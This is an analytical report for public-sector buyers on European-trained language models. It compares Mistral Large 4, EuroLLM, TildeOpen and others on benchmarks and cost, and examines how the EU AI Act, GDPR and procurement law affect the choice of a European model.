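The performance a buyer gives up by choosing a European-trained model depends on the model and the task. In late 2026 the options range from Mistral's Large 4, with about a trillion parameters, to research models less than a thirtieth its size. Large 4 roughly matches the best Chinese open-weight models at coding but trails them overall. Some of the small models write better Latvian or Estonian than foreign models of similar size, but answer fewer factual questions correctly.

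### Commercial models

Mistral released a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and the weights on 29 October. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reports that independent tests ranked the preview as the best model from outside the United States and China. Large 4 is a "mixture of experts", a model with many parts that uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, puts the total at 1.05 trillion parameters, of which about 50 billion are used for each token. Running the model therefore takes much less computation than its size suggests, though the whole file still has to fit in memory.

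*Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch in its own European data centres, using 4,000 Nvidia processors for about two months. That is roughly 5.8 million processor-hours, which would have cost about $14 million at the 2026 rental price of $2.35 an hour that Raconteur gives. The real cost was probably a good deal higher, since the newest chips rent for more and this estimate leaves out staff, data, failed experiments and later tuning.

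The training text covers more than 160 languages, including every official EU language. Mistral has disclosed less about where its text comes from. For Large 3, the previous flagship, the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* page records no published information on the data used for either the first training run or the fine-tuning.

Mistral released Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, in December 2025 under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use and resale. In March 2026 it released Small 4 under the same licence. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Small 4 has 119 billion parameters, with 6 billion active at a time, and is a 242-gigabyte download. Many public bodies that only want to summarise or search documents could start with this model.

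### EU-funded and national models

The publicly funded models are much smaller, and their developers usually publish more about them. A group of universities and companies centred on the technical university in Lisbon built EuroLLM with EU research money. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a model of 22.6 billion parameters, trained on about 4 trillion tokens in all 24 official EU languages and 11 others. The group released the weights, the multilingual web data and the code.

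EuroLLM also shows how hard it is to train a model without foreign help. Its developers used Alibaba's Qwen models to write about 1.7 million mathematics examples for the last phase of training. For fine-tuning, they generated answers with several open models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. EuroLLM therefore learned partly from Chinese and American models, though it does not need them to run.

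TildeOpen, from the Latvian language-technology company Tilde, has 30 billion parameters and covers 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier European models still underrepresented small languages. It reports that about half of EuroLLM's training data was English, and only 9% covered all the European languages other than Russian and the largest Western ones.

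Tilde had the same shortage of text, with 0.5 billion unique tokens of Maltese against 397 billion of English. It repeated documents in the smaller languages up to 2.5 times. It also gave the languages roughly equal shares at the start and end of training, and let the larger ones make up most of the data only in between.

OpenEuroLLM, the third EU-funded effort, is a consortium of about 20 universities, companies and computing centres led by Charles University in Prague. It began in February 2025 with a three-year budget of €37.4 million, and aims to produce a family of open models for all the official EU languages.

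National programmes vary more. Spain's ALIA comes from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, and Italy's Minerva from Sapienza University in Rome. In the Netherlands, the research organisation TNO and two public partners started GPT-NL with €13.5 million from the economics ministry, and promised to train only on text they had the right to use. Poland's PLLuM is a family of models from a consortium led by a university in Wrocław. Several of the PLLuM models are adapted from Meta's Llama, an American base model, so they are not European-trained.

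| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training text | Computers | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 1.05 trillion | 160+ languages | Mistral's own | Mistral's own, with limits on resale |
| EuroLLM-22B | Universities and companies, several countries | 22.6 billion | 4 trillion tokens | EU supercomputers | Apache 2.0 |
| TildeOpen | Tilde, Latvia | 30 billion | 2 trillion tokens | LUMI, Finland | CC BY 4.0 |
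| Apertus | Two federal universities and a computing centre, Switzerland | 70 billion | 15 trillion tokens | Swiss national centre | Apache 2.0 |
| ALIA-40b | Barcelona Supercomputing Center, Spain | 40 billion | 6.7 trillion tokens | MareNostrum 5, Spain | Apache 2.0 |
| Minerva | Sapienza University, Italy | 7 billion | About 2.5 trillion tokens | Leonardo, Italy | Apache 2.0 |

### Public computers and who may use them

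Small developers could hardly train such models without public supercomputers. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership of the EU, national governments and industry, buys the machines and awards time on them through open calls. Tilde won the EU's Large AI Grand Challenge, the contest for small and medium-sized firms, and trained its model on 768 AMD processors in the LUMI supercomputer for about 1.5 million processor-hours. At the rental price used above, that time would cost up to $3.5 million, though LUMI's older chips would rent for less. The EuroLLM group received three EuroHPC grants.

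AI factories extend this system, and the EU had selected 19 of them by October 2025. Each one combines a EuroHPC supercomputer with staff who help developers use it. Start-ups and smaller companies have priority and can get free computing time for innovation projects. Researchers and public bodies can also apply. Applicants generally have to be based in the EU or in a country that takes part in the relevant EU programme.

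The planned gigafactories would be far larger, with around 100,000 advanced processors each, 25 times as many as Mistral used for Large 4. Private investors are to supply most of the money, so paying customers will probably use much of the capacity. Until the gigafactories open, a European developer that wants to train at that scale has to find its own computers.

Public supercomputer grants lower the cost of producing a European-trained model, but they don't give a ministry somewhere to run it. The grants cover fixed projects, while an assistant that thousands of civil servants use has to be available every working day. The buyer therefore still has to pay for a server or a cloud service.

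### Results against American and Chinese models

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, published a new version of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. The index combines nine tests and counts office work, coding, science and general ability equally. Tests with private questions or answers, which are harder for developers to train for, make up 60% of the score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, but its developer had not yet released the weights. Among models that anyone could download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 led with 32.

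Large 4 scores 26 on this index, less than half the leader's score, and comes tenth of the 23 models in the comparison Maier cites. American developers released stronger models within weeks. Even Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small and cheap model, scores 36.

The preview had scored 38 on the previous version of the index. 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, notes that this placed it 64th of 225 models, one point behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The new tests are harder, so the drop to 26 doesn't mean the model got worse. But the gap to DeepSeek grew to six points, perhaps partly because DeepSeek had updated its model in the meantime.

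Large 4 does comparatively well at coding. Three more weeks of training raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests programming tasks at the command line, from 28% to 41%. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that GLM-5.3 scored 40%. The two models score about the same on a broader coding index, but Large 4 uses 47% fewer tokens per task, which lowers the cost.

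Mistral's claim to have the best open-weight model for coding is less secure. It rests partly on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a software project's maintainer would accept the model's changes. Mistral reports 19.7% for Large 4 and 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Artificial Analysis, using its own software, measured 28% for an updated version of the same DeepSeek model and 46% for Claude Opus 5.5. The two DeepSeek results don't contradict each other, since the version and set-up differ, but a lead of 0.4 points could easily vanish under different test conditions.

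Mistral commissioned a blind comparison of programming answers in which graders preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 on 64% of prompts, to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 56%, and to Claude Opus 5.5 on only 22%. A public body that wants to modernise old software would notice the gap between Large 4 and Claude.

Mistral also advertises Large 4 for cyber defence. The preview scored 82% on a test of reproducing and repairing real software flaws, the highest score of any model. But Maier points out that several leading American models score near zero because they refuse the task. On the wider cybersecurity index, two Chinese open models beat Large 4. A security team may still prefer Large 4 if other models keep refusing its requests, though this advantage comes more from Mistral's policy on refusals than from greater skill.

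### Results in smaller European languages

The general index gives little information about performance in Estonian or Maltese. The broadest comparison on official EU languages is in *EuroLLM-22B*, a paper by the model's developers that tests it against European and foreign models. Three other language models judged whether each answer to the knowledge questions matched the correct one. For translation, the paper uses COMET, a program that scores a translation against the source text and a human version. The table gives averages over the official EU languages, out of 100.

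| Model | Origin | Exam questions | Harder exam questions | Translation, 2024 test | Translation, 2025 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | EU-funded | 65.6 | 46.8 | 83.9 | 80.9 |
| Apertus-70B | Switzerland | 61.7 | 37.8 | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | France | 76.0 | 65.6 | 79.7 | 70.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | US (Google) | 75.8 | 61.6 | 84.0 | 83.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | US (Meta) | 79.9 | 68.0 | 82.2 | 77.2 |
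| Qwen 3 32B | China (Alibaba) | 79.9 | 71.3 | 81.8 | 75.9 |

On exam questions, the publicly funded models trail foreign ones by 10 points or more, even though every question was in a language they were built for. Mistral's model keeps up with Gemma on knowledge but trails it on translation. EuroLLM ties with Gemma on the older translation test and trails it by three points on the newer one. A focus on European languages seems to help with translation more than with knowledge.

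Bergmanis and colleagues had two professional editors for each language, all native speakers, mark mistakes in Latvian and Estonian texts, with between about 2,100 and 4,000 words from each model. In Latvian, TildeOpen made fewer than one error per 100 words, EuroLLM three and Google's Gemma 2 almost ten. At Gemma 2's rate, correcting a letter might take a civil servant as much work as writing it. In Estonian, TildeOpen made slightly more errors than in Latvian, but still fewer than a third as many as Gemma 2.

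TildeOpen did less well on factual questions. On national school exams in their original languages, it answered 66.6% correctly, ahead of ALIA and EuroLLM at about 62.5% but behind Gemma 2 at 71.2%. The three European models scored much closer together on American exam questions translated into European languages, so locally written tests can show differences that don't appear in translated ones.

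The Tilde team ran these tests on its own model with a small sample of text, and Gemma 2 dates from 2024. The most useful comparison with a large commercial model is a translation test from July 2025, in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 0.842 on the COMET scale, TildeOpen 0.834 and EuroLLM 0.825. Tilde's developers point out that GPT-4.1 is perhaps 60 times larger than their model, which makes the narrow gap impressive. But buyers could already get slightly better translations from a general American model than from a specialised European one more than a year ago.

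Local data thus gives a measurable advantage over open models of similar size, mostly in grammar and natural phrasing, but it does not make up for a smaller model's weaker knowledge. Neither study tests a model released in 2026, and American and Chinese models have improved a lot since the studies were done. The largest foreign models probably now lead in most official EU languages, including many of the smaller ones. This is least certain for languages such as Maltese and Irish, for which even Tilde could find very little text.

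Control over the training data also lets a developer filter out propaganda, a benefit that language scores don't measure. Tilde removed websites linked to Russian state propaganda, including a network that apparently publishes millions of articles mainly so that AI developers will train on them. It then grouped the remaining Russian text by topic and dropped groups with keywords about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents. A Latvian ministry may welcome this, but the filter presumably also removed honest Russian writing on those subjects. The advantage for a buyer is that Tilde has described its filtering.

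### What to check before buying

Buyers can use published scores to shorten the list of candidates, but to choose one they still need to test the models on their own documents. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of tests in Icelandic, shows that EuroEval, a leaderboard for European languages, relies partly on machine-translated American questions. A model can do well on those questions and still write a clumsy reply to a citizen. In the buyer's own test, the people who mark the answers should not know which model wrote them.

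The test also has to be large enough. With 300 tasks and a success rate of around 80%, a gap of three percentage points between two models could easily be chance. The buyer should also test the exact version it will run, because compressing a model can reduce its quality somewhat. Mistral, for example, offers a compressed version of Large 4 that fits on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 processors.

Price per token is a poor guide to total cost. Mistral charges $0.70 per million tokens of input and $2.10 per million of output for Large 4. A ministry that sends a billion tokens a month and receives 200 million would pay about $1,120 a month for remote access. To run the model itself, renting four processors around the clock at $2.35 an hour each would cost nearly $6,900 a month, and the chips Large 4 needs probably cost more than that. The ministry would also need staff and a back-up. Running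 the model itself makes sense if the ministry values the control or has several times as much work.

The cost of using a model also depends on how much text it produces. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per test task at its highest effort and $0.98 at its lowest, where it still scored 35, nine points above Large 4. A buyer satisfied with Large 4's performance should compare it with American models at their cheap settings. Cost also varies by language, because many models split smaller languages into more tokens than English. The same sentence can cost several times as much in Latvian. Tilde designed its model to avoid this for 17 languages.

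A lawyer needs to check the licence even when the weights are free. Anyone may download, modify and use Large 4 commercially, but a company that offers it to others as a service needs a separate agreement with Mistral. A state-owned IT company that runs software for several ministries would need to check whether this applies to it. The Apache licence on EuroLLM, ALIA and Mistral's Small 4 has no such condition.

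Finally, the buyer needs to know who will improve the model. Mistral took about ten months to get from Large 3 to Large 4. It has a science team of roughly 300 people and new money from its September funding round. Tilde relied on an EU prize, a supercomputer award and Latvia's share of the EU recovery fund, and has to find new support for each large training run. In March 2026 TildeOpen was still a base model that its developers had not yet fine-tuned into an assistant. A buyer that picks a research model should budget for someone to fine-tune it, and to do so again when a better base model appears.

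## Checking whether the AI Act and data protection law favour European training

A European developer and an American one have almost the same duties under the AI Act when they offer a general-purpose model in the EU. The Act's articles support the European Commission's remark, in its June 2026 proposal, that the Act does not cover sovereignty, though the Commission had an interest in pointing out a gap it was proposing to fill. Where these duties have unequal effects, they work against training in Europe at least as often as for it.

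### Who the AI Act covers, and since when

Article 2(1)(a) of the AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, according to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *EU AI Act*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts remote access, downloads and built-in software as placing a model on the market. It treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and the model can generate language, images or video. Training a model with about a billion parameters typically takes that many operations.

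The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could investigate and fine model providers only from 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while Mistral's Large 4 had to comply on the day of its release.

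The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. But the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change the duties for models or the dates they apply. In the chapter on models (Articles 51 to 56), it changed only Article 56(6), which covers how the Commission assesses voluntary codes of practice.

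The European Commission's AI Office can now demand information, test a model, require changes, impose fines or have a model withdrawn. The Commission says the office will normally try technical talks with the developer first. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which judged the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising models by 2030. Weak enforcement would probably help developers outside the EU most, because those based in the EU would find it harder to ignore the office's requests.

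### The duties one by one

| Duty | Article | Depends on origin? | Are open-source models exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | 53(1)(a) | No | Yes, below the systemic-risk threshold |
| Information for companies that build on the model | 53(1)(b) | No | Yes, below the threshold |
| Copyright policy | 53(1)(c) | No | No |
| Public summary of training content | 53(1)(d) | No | No |
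| Authorised representative in the EU | 54 | Yes, only for developers based outside the EU | Yes, below the threshold |
| Notice to the Commission of a systemic-risk model | 52 | No | No |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security for systemic-risk models | 55 | No | No |

The requirement to appoint a representative is the only one that depends on where the provider is established. Under Article 54(1), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54*, a provider established outside the EU must appoint a representative before placing a model on the EU market. The representative deals with the AI Office on the provider's behalf. Friedl (2025) warns that the authorities can restrict or prohibit a model if its provider fails to appoint one.

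The duty to appoint a representative depends on where the developer is based, not where it trains the model. An American company that trained a model in Finland would need a representative, but Mistral would not need one even if it trained in Texas. The cost is trivial for OpenAI or Google but could matter to a small foreign developer. The makers of Apertus, the open Swiss model, are probably exempt.

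### Which models cross the systemic-risk threshold

Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text. For EuroLLM-22B, that is 6 × 22.6 billion × 4 trillion, or about 5.4 × 10²³ operations. The table applies the same calculation to the other publicly funded models, without counting later fine-tuning.

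| Model | Estimated training operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1% |
| TildeOpen | 3.6 × 10²³ | 4% |
| EuroLLM-22B | 5.4 × 10²³ | 5% |
| ALIA-40b | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 16% |
| Apertus | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% |

Mistral's Large 4 is probably above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Its training took about 5.8 million processor-hours, so each processor would have had to average 480 trillion operations a second to reach the threshold. Nvidia's B200 chip has a peak of more than 2,000 trillion, and large training runs often achieve at least a third of the peak. If Mistral used chips of that generation, it passed the threshold comfortably.

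The flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are almost certainly above the threshold too. The heaviest duties therefore fall mostly on American companies, but also on the strongest European one. Some Chinese models avoid these duties because they fall below the threshold. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, for example, would have needed about 52 trillion tokens of text to reach it, more than three times what Apertus used.

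The EU's own Frontier AI Grand Challenge could also produce a systemic-risk model. If the winning model has the minimum of 400 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token, it will cross the threshold after training on about 4 trillion tokens, roughly the size of EuroLLM's training text. A mixture-of-experts model would need more tokens to reach it.

### Relief for open models and fine-tuning

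Article 53(2) exempts open-source models from the documentation duties, and *Article 54* exempts their developers from appointing a representative. Neither exemption covers models that reach the systemic-risk threshold. To qualify, a model must have a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, and its developer must publish the weights and information on the architecture and use. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a developer loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use under a second licence.

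EuroLLM, ALIA, Minerva and Mistral's Small 4 should all qualify for the exemption, since they have Apache licences and are well below the threshold. Large 4 probably wouldn't qualify even if it were smaller, because its licence limits resale. Qwen 3 32B also has an Apache licence, so the exemption helps Alibaba in the same way as it helps the Barcelona Supercomputing Center.

The rules are even more lenient on fine-tuning. According to the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. A third of Apertus's training computation is nearly four times what EuroLLM's entire training used. A company that exceeds the limit has to document only its own changes, unless the original is a systemic-risk model. In that case, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according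 to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

A Commission spokesperson defended the limit in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, saying that many EU businesses modify existing models and should not be unduly burdened. The limit is sensible, but it makes building on a foreign model easier than training a new one. A start-up in Lyon that fine-tunes Qwen has no model documentation to write, while a competitor that trains its own model and keeps it closed has to write all of it.

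The start-up does run one risk, which is that the model duties could fall on it. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* notes that the original developer keeps these duties unless it explicitly excludes the EU market. If the developer does exclude it, they can pass to the European company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU.

### Copyright and training abroad

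Copyright law does distinguish between training in Europe and training elsewhere. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the right, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. A developer that ignores such a notice while training in France may infringe French copyright. If it copies the same work in Virginia, American law applies, and it has no equivalent opt-out.

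Article 53(1)(c) narrows this gap by requiring every provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the opt-outs. Recital 106, in the Act's preamble, adds that this duty applies wherever the training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage in the EU by following lower copyright standards abroad.

Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* (2024) objects that the recital goes further than the article it supports. The article does not mention training abroad, and copyright law normally applies only within its own territory. The objection is serious because a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot create a duty by itself. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, examines in more detail whether the Act improperly extends beyond Europe.

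Even if the recital prevails, both developers owe the Commission a policy, but authors can also sue the one in France under French law. This is only a modest reason to train outside the EU, because lawsuits in American courts can be expensive too. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

### Costs and fines for small developers

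Much of the cost of compliance is the same for a small model as for a large one. If the documentation, copyright policy and training summary cost $300,000 per model (an invented figure), they would add about 2% to the estimated processor cost of Large 4 and about 9% to TildeOpen's, but only 0.03% to a training run that costs $1 billion. Tilde avoids part of the expense by publishing its model openly. The fixed costs are hardest for small developers that want to sell closed models to bear, because they can't do the same, and this group includes many American start-ups.

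Mistral has to test models above the threshold for the same dangers as its much richer rivals do, including help with biological weapons and loss of human control. Some of that work grows with the number of models and users, but a company needs a competent safety team to release even one.

The maximum fine is also harsher for small companies. Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, it is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million applies to any company with turnover below €500 million. For a developer with €20 million in sales, that is 75% of annual turnover, compared with 3% for Google. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to impose the maximum on a small laboratory, but investors and insurers may still take the maximum into account.

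The 2026 amendments do little for small companies that train models. They extended several kinds of relief from small and medium-sized firms to "small mid-caps", which the Council of the European Union describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The new Article 99(6a) gives small mid-caps the lower of the two maximum fines, but it applies only to fines under Article 99. It does not change Article 101, which covers fines for providers of general-purpose AI models. The simplified documentation form is for high-risk systems, so a small company that sells a recruitment tool gets more help than one that trains the model inside it.

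### Personal data in training

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has no rule about where a developer must train a model. It applies to personal data in the training text, such as names and social media posts, and later to what users type into the model.

A developer needs a legal basis to train on personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in Opinion 28/2024 that "legitimate interest" can be that basis. The developer must show that it needs the data for a lawful purpose and that people's rights do not outweigh that purpose. The test is the same for Mistral, a French company, and Meta, an American one.

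However, the GDPR applies more broadly to companies established in the EU than to those outside it. Article 3 covers a company established in the EU even when it processes the data elsewhere. It covers a company with no EU establishment only if the company offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. A Californian start-up that trained on web pages before it had any European customers can therefore argue that the GDPR did not apply to the training. A start-up in Paris cannot make that argument, and regulators can also enforce the law against it more easily.

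The Board added that unlawful training can affect whether a later user may lawfully use the model. A ministry should therefore ask how the developer handled personal data, even if the developer is based in France.

The AI Act amendments leave the GDPR largely intact. A new Article 4a allows AI model providers, wherever they are based, to use sensitive data such as health records under strict conditions to detect and correct bias. Agence Europe's *New wave of EU simplifications for small mid-cap companies approved* reports a June 2026 deal to extend relief from GDPR record-keeping to companies with fewer than 1,000 employees that also meet a financial limit.

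### Transfers of personal data abroad

A buyer is more likely to be affected by the GDPR's rules on transferring personal data abroad (Articles 44 to 50). Data can go to countries whose protection the Commission considers adequate, including Switzerland, and to American companies that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The Commission has not recognised China's protection as adequate, so anyone sending data there needs other safeguards, usually standard contractual clauses, and must check that they work in practice.

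The data transfer rules depend on where the data goes. A hospital that runs Qwen, a Chinese model, on its own servers transfers nothing to China. If it uses Mistral's remote service and chooses processing in the United States, it transfers data there, although the model is French. The rules therefore give buyers a reason to prefer European hosting. Running an American model in Frankfurt can address much of the concern about transfers, but the buyer still has to check whether the supplier's staff can see the data from outside the EU.

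### Delayed and withheld products

American companies have held some AI products back from the EU. Google launched its chatbot Bard there in July 2023, about four months after the United States and Britain, after the Irish privacy regulator raised questions. Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones until spring 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, gives companies based in the EU no right to use the models directly, though they may use products that contain them.

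All three decisions came before the AI Act's model duties applied, so they are poor evidence about those duties. Since the duties took effect, Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5 to European customers on the same day as customers elsewhere. One release proves little, but it shows that a leading developer was willing to offer its newest model under the Act.

A delay helps a European developer only if the developer has a comparable product ready. It can also hurt European teams that build on foreign models. A team that wanted to adapt Llama 4, as Poland's PLLuM consortium did with an earlier Llama, would have to find another base model, and the strongest open ones are Chinese.

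### Whether compliance makes a European model easier to buy

A public buyer needs to know what a model can do, where it fails and what its developer trained it on, so a supplier that already has this documented saves the buyer time. American suppliers owe the same documents as European ones, and companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office if they don't get them, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The open-source exemption may even entitle a software company to fewer formal documents for EuroLLM than for GPT-6, though EuroLLM's developers have published far more about their data.

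The AI Act's duty to publish a training summary already applied when Mistral released Large 3. The model's page in the European Open Source AI Index records no published training data. This doesn't establish a breach of the Act, but it does mean a buyer can't assume that a French developer will be open about its data.

Developers can sign the general-purpose AI code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act, but a signature is no better as an indicator of origin. Mistral signed in 2025, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta refused. A buyer that preferred signatories would rule out Meta and keep most of Mistral's main American competitors. A signature is also limited evidence of compliance, because the amending regulation confirms that the codes do not create a legal presumption of it.

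The buyer's own duties depend on what it uses the model for. If a city uses AI to decide who qualifies for housing benefit, the high-risk rules will apply from December 2027 whether the model comes from Paris or San Francisco. A European supplier may know those rules better and have lawyers nearby. The city can check whether that makes a difference by sending every supplier the same questions about training data, known weaknesses and data transfers, and comparing the answers.

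## What a public buyer may lawfully demand today

A ministry that would like a European model can lawfully set strict requirements for how well the model works, where its data goes and what happens if the supplier withdraws. It has far less freedom to set conditions on where the model was trained or who owns its developer. These limits come from trade agreements and *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), and they protect American suppliers much better than Chinese ones.

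### Which contracts the Directive covers

The Directive applies to supplies and most services above a threshold, which since January 2026 has been €140,000 for central government and €216,000 for regional and local bodies. The buyer counts the contract's value over its whole term, or over 48 months if it has no fixed end, and may not split a purchase to stay below the threshold.

Some AI contracts can fall below the Directive's threshold. Remote access to Mistral's Large 4, for example, costs a ministry about $1,120 a month, or $54,000 over four years, which is well below it. Renting processors to run the model on its own would give the ministry more control, but it would cost at least $331,000 over the same period, so the ministry would have to follow the Directive's stricter procedure.

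National rules govern contracts below the threshold. The EU treaties still forbid discrimination against companies from other member states if the contract is likely to interest them, so a French ministry can't reserve such a contract for French firms. But the main trade agreement that protects American suppliers does not cover contracts this small. A ministry can therefore favour EU models with less legal risk than above the threshold, unless national law forbids it.

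### Minimum requirements

Article 18 of the Directive requires buyers to treat all bidders equally and to act transparently and proportionately. It also prohibits designing a tender with the intention of unduly favouring certain companies. An internal memo in which an official asks for "a way to buy Mistral" could therefore invalidate a tender whose requirements would otherwise be defensible.

Under Article 42 of the EU's public procurement directive, specifications may not refer to a particular make, source, origin or type of production in a way that favours or eliminates certain companies or products, unless the subject of the contract justifies it. A buyer that can't otherwise describe what it needs precisely enough may name a product, but must add the words "or equivalent". In 1995, the Court of Justice enforced an earlier version of this rule against the Netherlands over a tender for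 a weather station that specified the UNIX operating system without those words.

Recent rulings strictly limit what public buyers can specify. The Belgian network operator Fluvius asked for sewage pipes made of clay or concrete, and DYKA, which makes plastic pipes, challenged this in court. According to a summary of the ruling by the law firm Beale & Co, a buyer cannot insist on a material unless no alternative meets the functional requirements.

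A hospital in Cluj, Romania, asked for a modular surgical robot, arguing that a one-piece robot would not fit in its operating theatres. The EU Court of Justice held that a buyer may refer to a specific make or source without adding "or equivalent" only if the reference follows "inevitably" from the subject of the contract (Mason Hayes & Curran, *EU Court clarifies technical specification rules*, 2026). It left the Romanian court to decide whether the hospital's requirements met that test.

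A requirement that a model be trained in the EU seems unlikely to pass that test in an ordinary purchase, because the same weights produce the same summaries of case files whether the computers that trained them were in Finland or Virginia.

### Award criteria

A buyer has more freedom when it awards points than when it sets minimum requirements. Under Article 67 of the EU's public procurement directive, an award criterion must relate to what the buyer is purchasing, but it can concern the production process even if that process does not change the product itself. The Court of Justice had already accepted this in 2012, in a case about points for fair-trade coffee in Dutch vending machines. Training is how a developer produces a model, so a ministry could argue that it may award points for training in Europe. This is probably the best argument under current law for favouring European-trained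 models.

The argument that buyers may award points for European training, as they may for fair-trade goods, has two weaknesses. Fair-trade criteria concern the conditions of production, which a grower in any country can meet, while points for European training depend on location alone. The criterion must also come with a way to check bidders' claims, which is difficult when a developer trained its model on rented computers in several countries.

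Buyers may award points only for criteria linked to the contract, as the Court's 2003 ruling on an Austrian electricity tender shows. The Court accepted that a buyer could give 45% of the points for renewable electricity. It rejected this buyer's criterion because it rewarded suppliers for the amount of green power they could produce beyond what the contract needed, and because the buyer could not check their figures. By the same reasoning, a ministry could probably give points for training the offered model with low-carbon electricity, but not for the supplier's total investment in European AI. The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would create an explicit legal basis for rewarding that kind of wider contribution.

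### Sample clauses

The table assumes an ordinary ministry that handles no classified information and is buying an AI assistant above the threshold. The verdicts are estimates because the Court has not ruled on any of these clauses.

| Clause | Likely status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Performs well in Estonian" | Lawful | Any developer can compete, and the buyer can test it |
| "Weights delivered to the buyer" | Lawful if the buyer needs a copy | Concerns what the supplier delivers, not its origin |
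| "Data stays in the EU" | Lawful for sensitive data | Suppliers from any country can use an EU data centre |
| "Data stays in Germany" | Doubtful | Favours one member state |
| "No foreign power can stop the service" | Doubtful as written | No bidder can prove it |
| "Trained in the EU", worth points | Doubtful | Concerns production, but rewards location alone |
| "Trained in the EU", as a minimum requirement | Unlawful | Names an origin that the task does not require |
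| "The supplier must have EU owners" | Unlawful against suppliers that a trade agreement protects | Denies them equal treatment |
| "Mistral Large 4", without "or equivalent" | Unlawful | Names one product |

**Language.** A requirement that a model "performs well" in a language needs a measurable threshold, such as native speakers accepting at least 90% of its answers to 300 test questions. The clause may help a model built for small languages, such as TildeOpen. It is legally safe because an American model could also win on it.

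Article 42 lets a buyer require the transfer of intellectual property rights, and a licensed copy of a model's weights is a smaller demand. A clause requiring such a copy excludes models that developers offer only by remote access, including Claude and GPT-6. Their developers could argue that "open-weight" is a type of product, like the modular robot in Cluj.

Whether the ministry could lawfully demand a copy of the model would depend on why it needs one. After the US government's order of June 2026, fear of losing access is a credible reason if the model helps an office pay benefits, but a weaker one if it drafts press releases. A safer clause would require the service to keep running for 12 months after the supplier withdraws. Bidders could then offer the weights, a sealed copy in the ministry's data centre, or a copy that an independent trustee releases in an emergency. A Chinese open-weight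 model would meet either requirement.

A ministry can easily defend a requirement to store medical files in the EU. It might struggle to defend the same requirement for documents it has already published, especially against a Swiss bidder, because EU privacy law allows transfers of personal data to Switzerland. Requiring storage in a single member state is riskier, because a 2018 EU regulation prohibits national requirements to keep non-personal data in one country unless public security justifies them. The prohibition also covers requirements that arise from consistent purchasing practice.

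If a German ministry's tender said that "no foreign power" may be able to interrupt the service, that would, read literally, include France. Even a French supplier that owns its servers relies on American chips and software updates. The ministry can get most of what it wants by asking questions whose answers it can check, such as who holds administrator access and whether the model runs without a connection to its developer. It could cut that connection once a year as a test. It could also require the supplier to report, within 24 hours, any government order to suspend the service.

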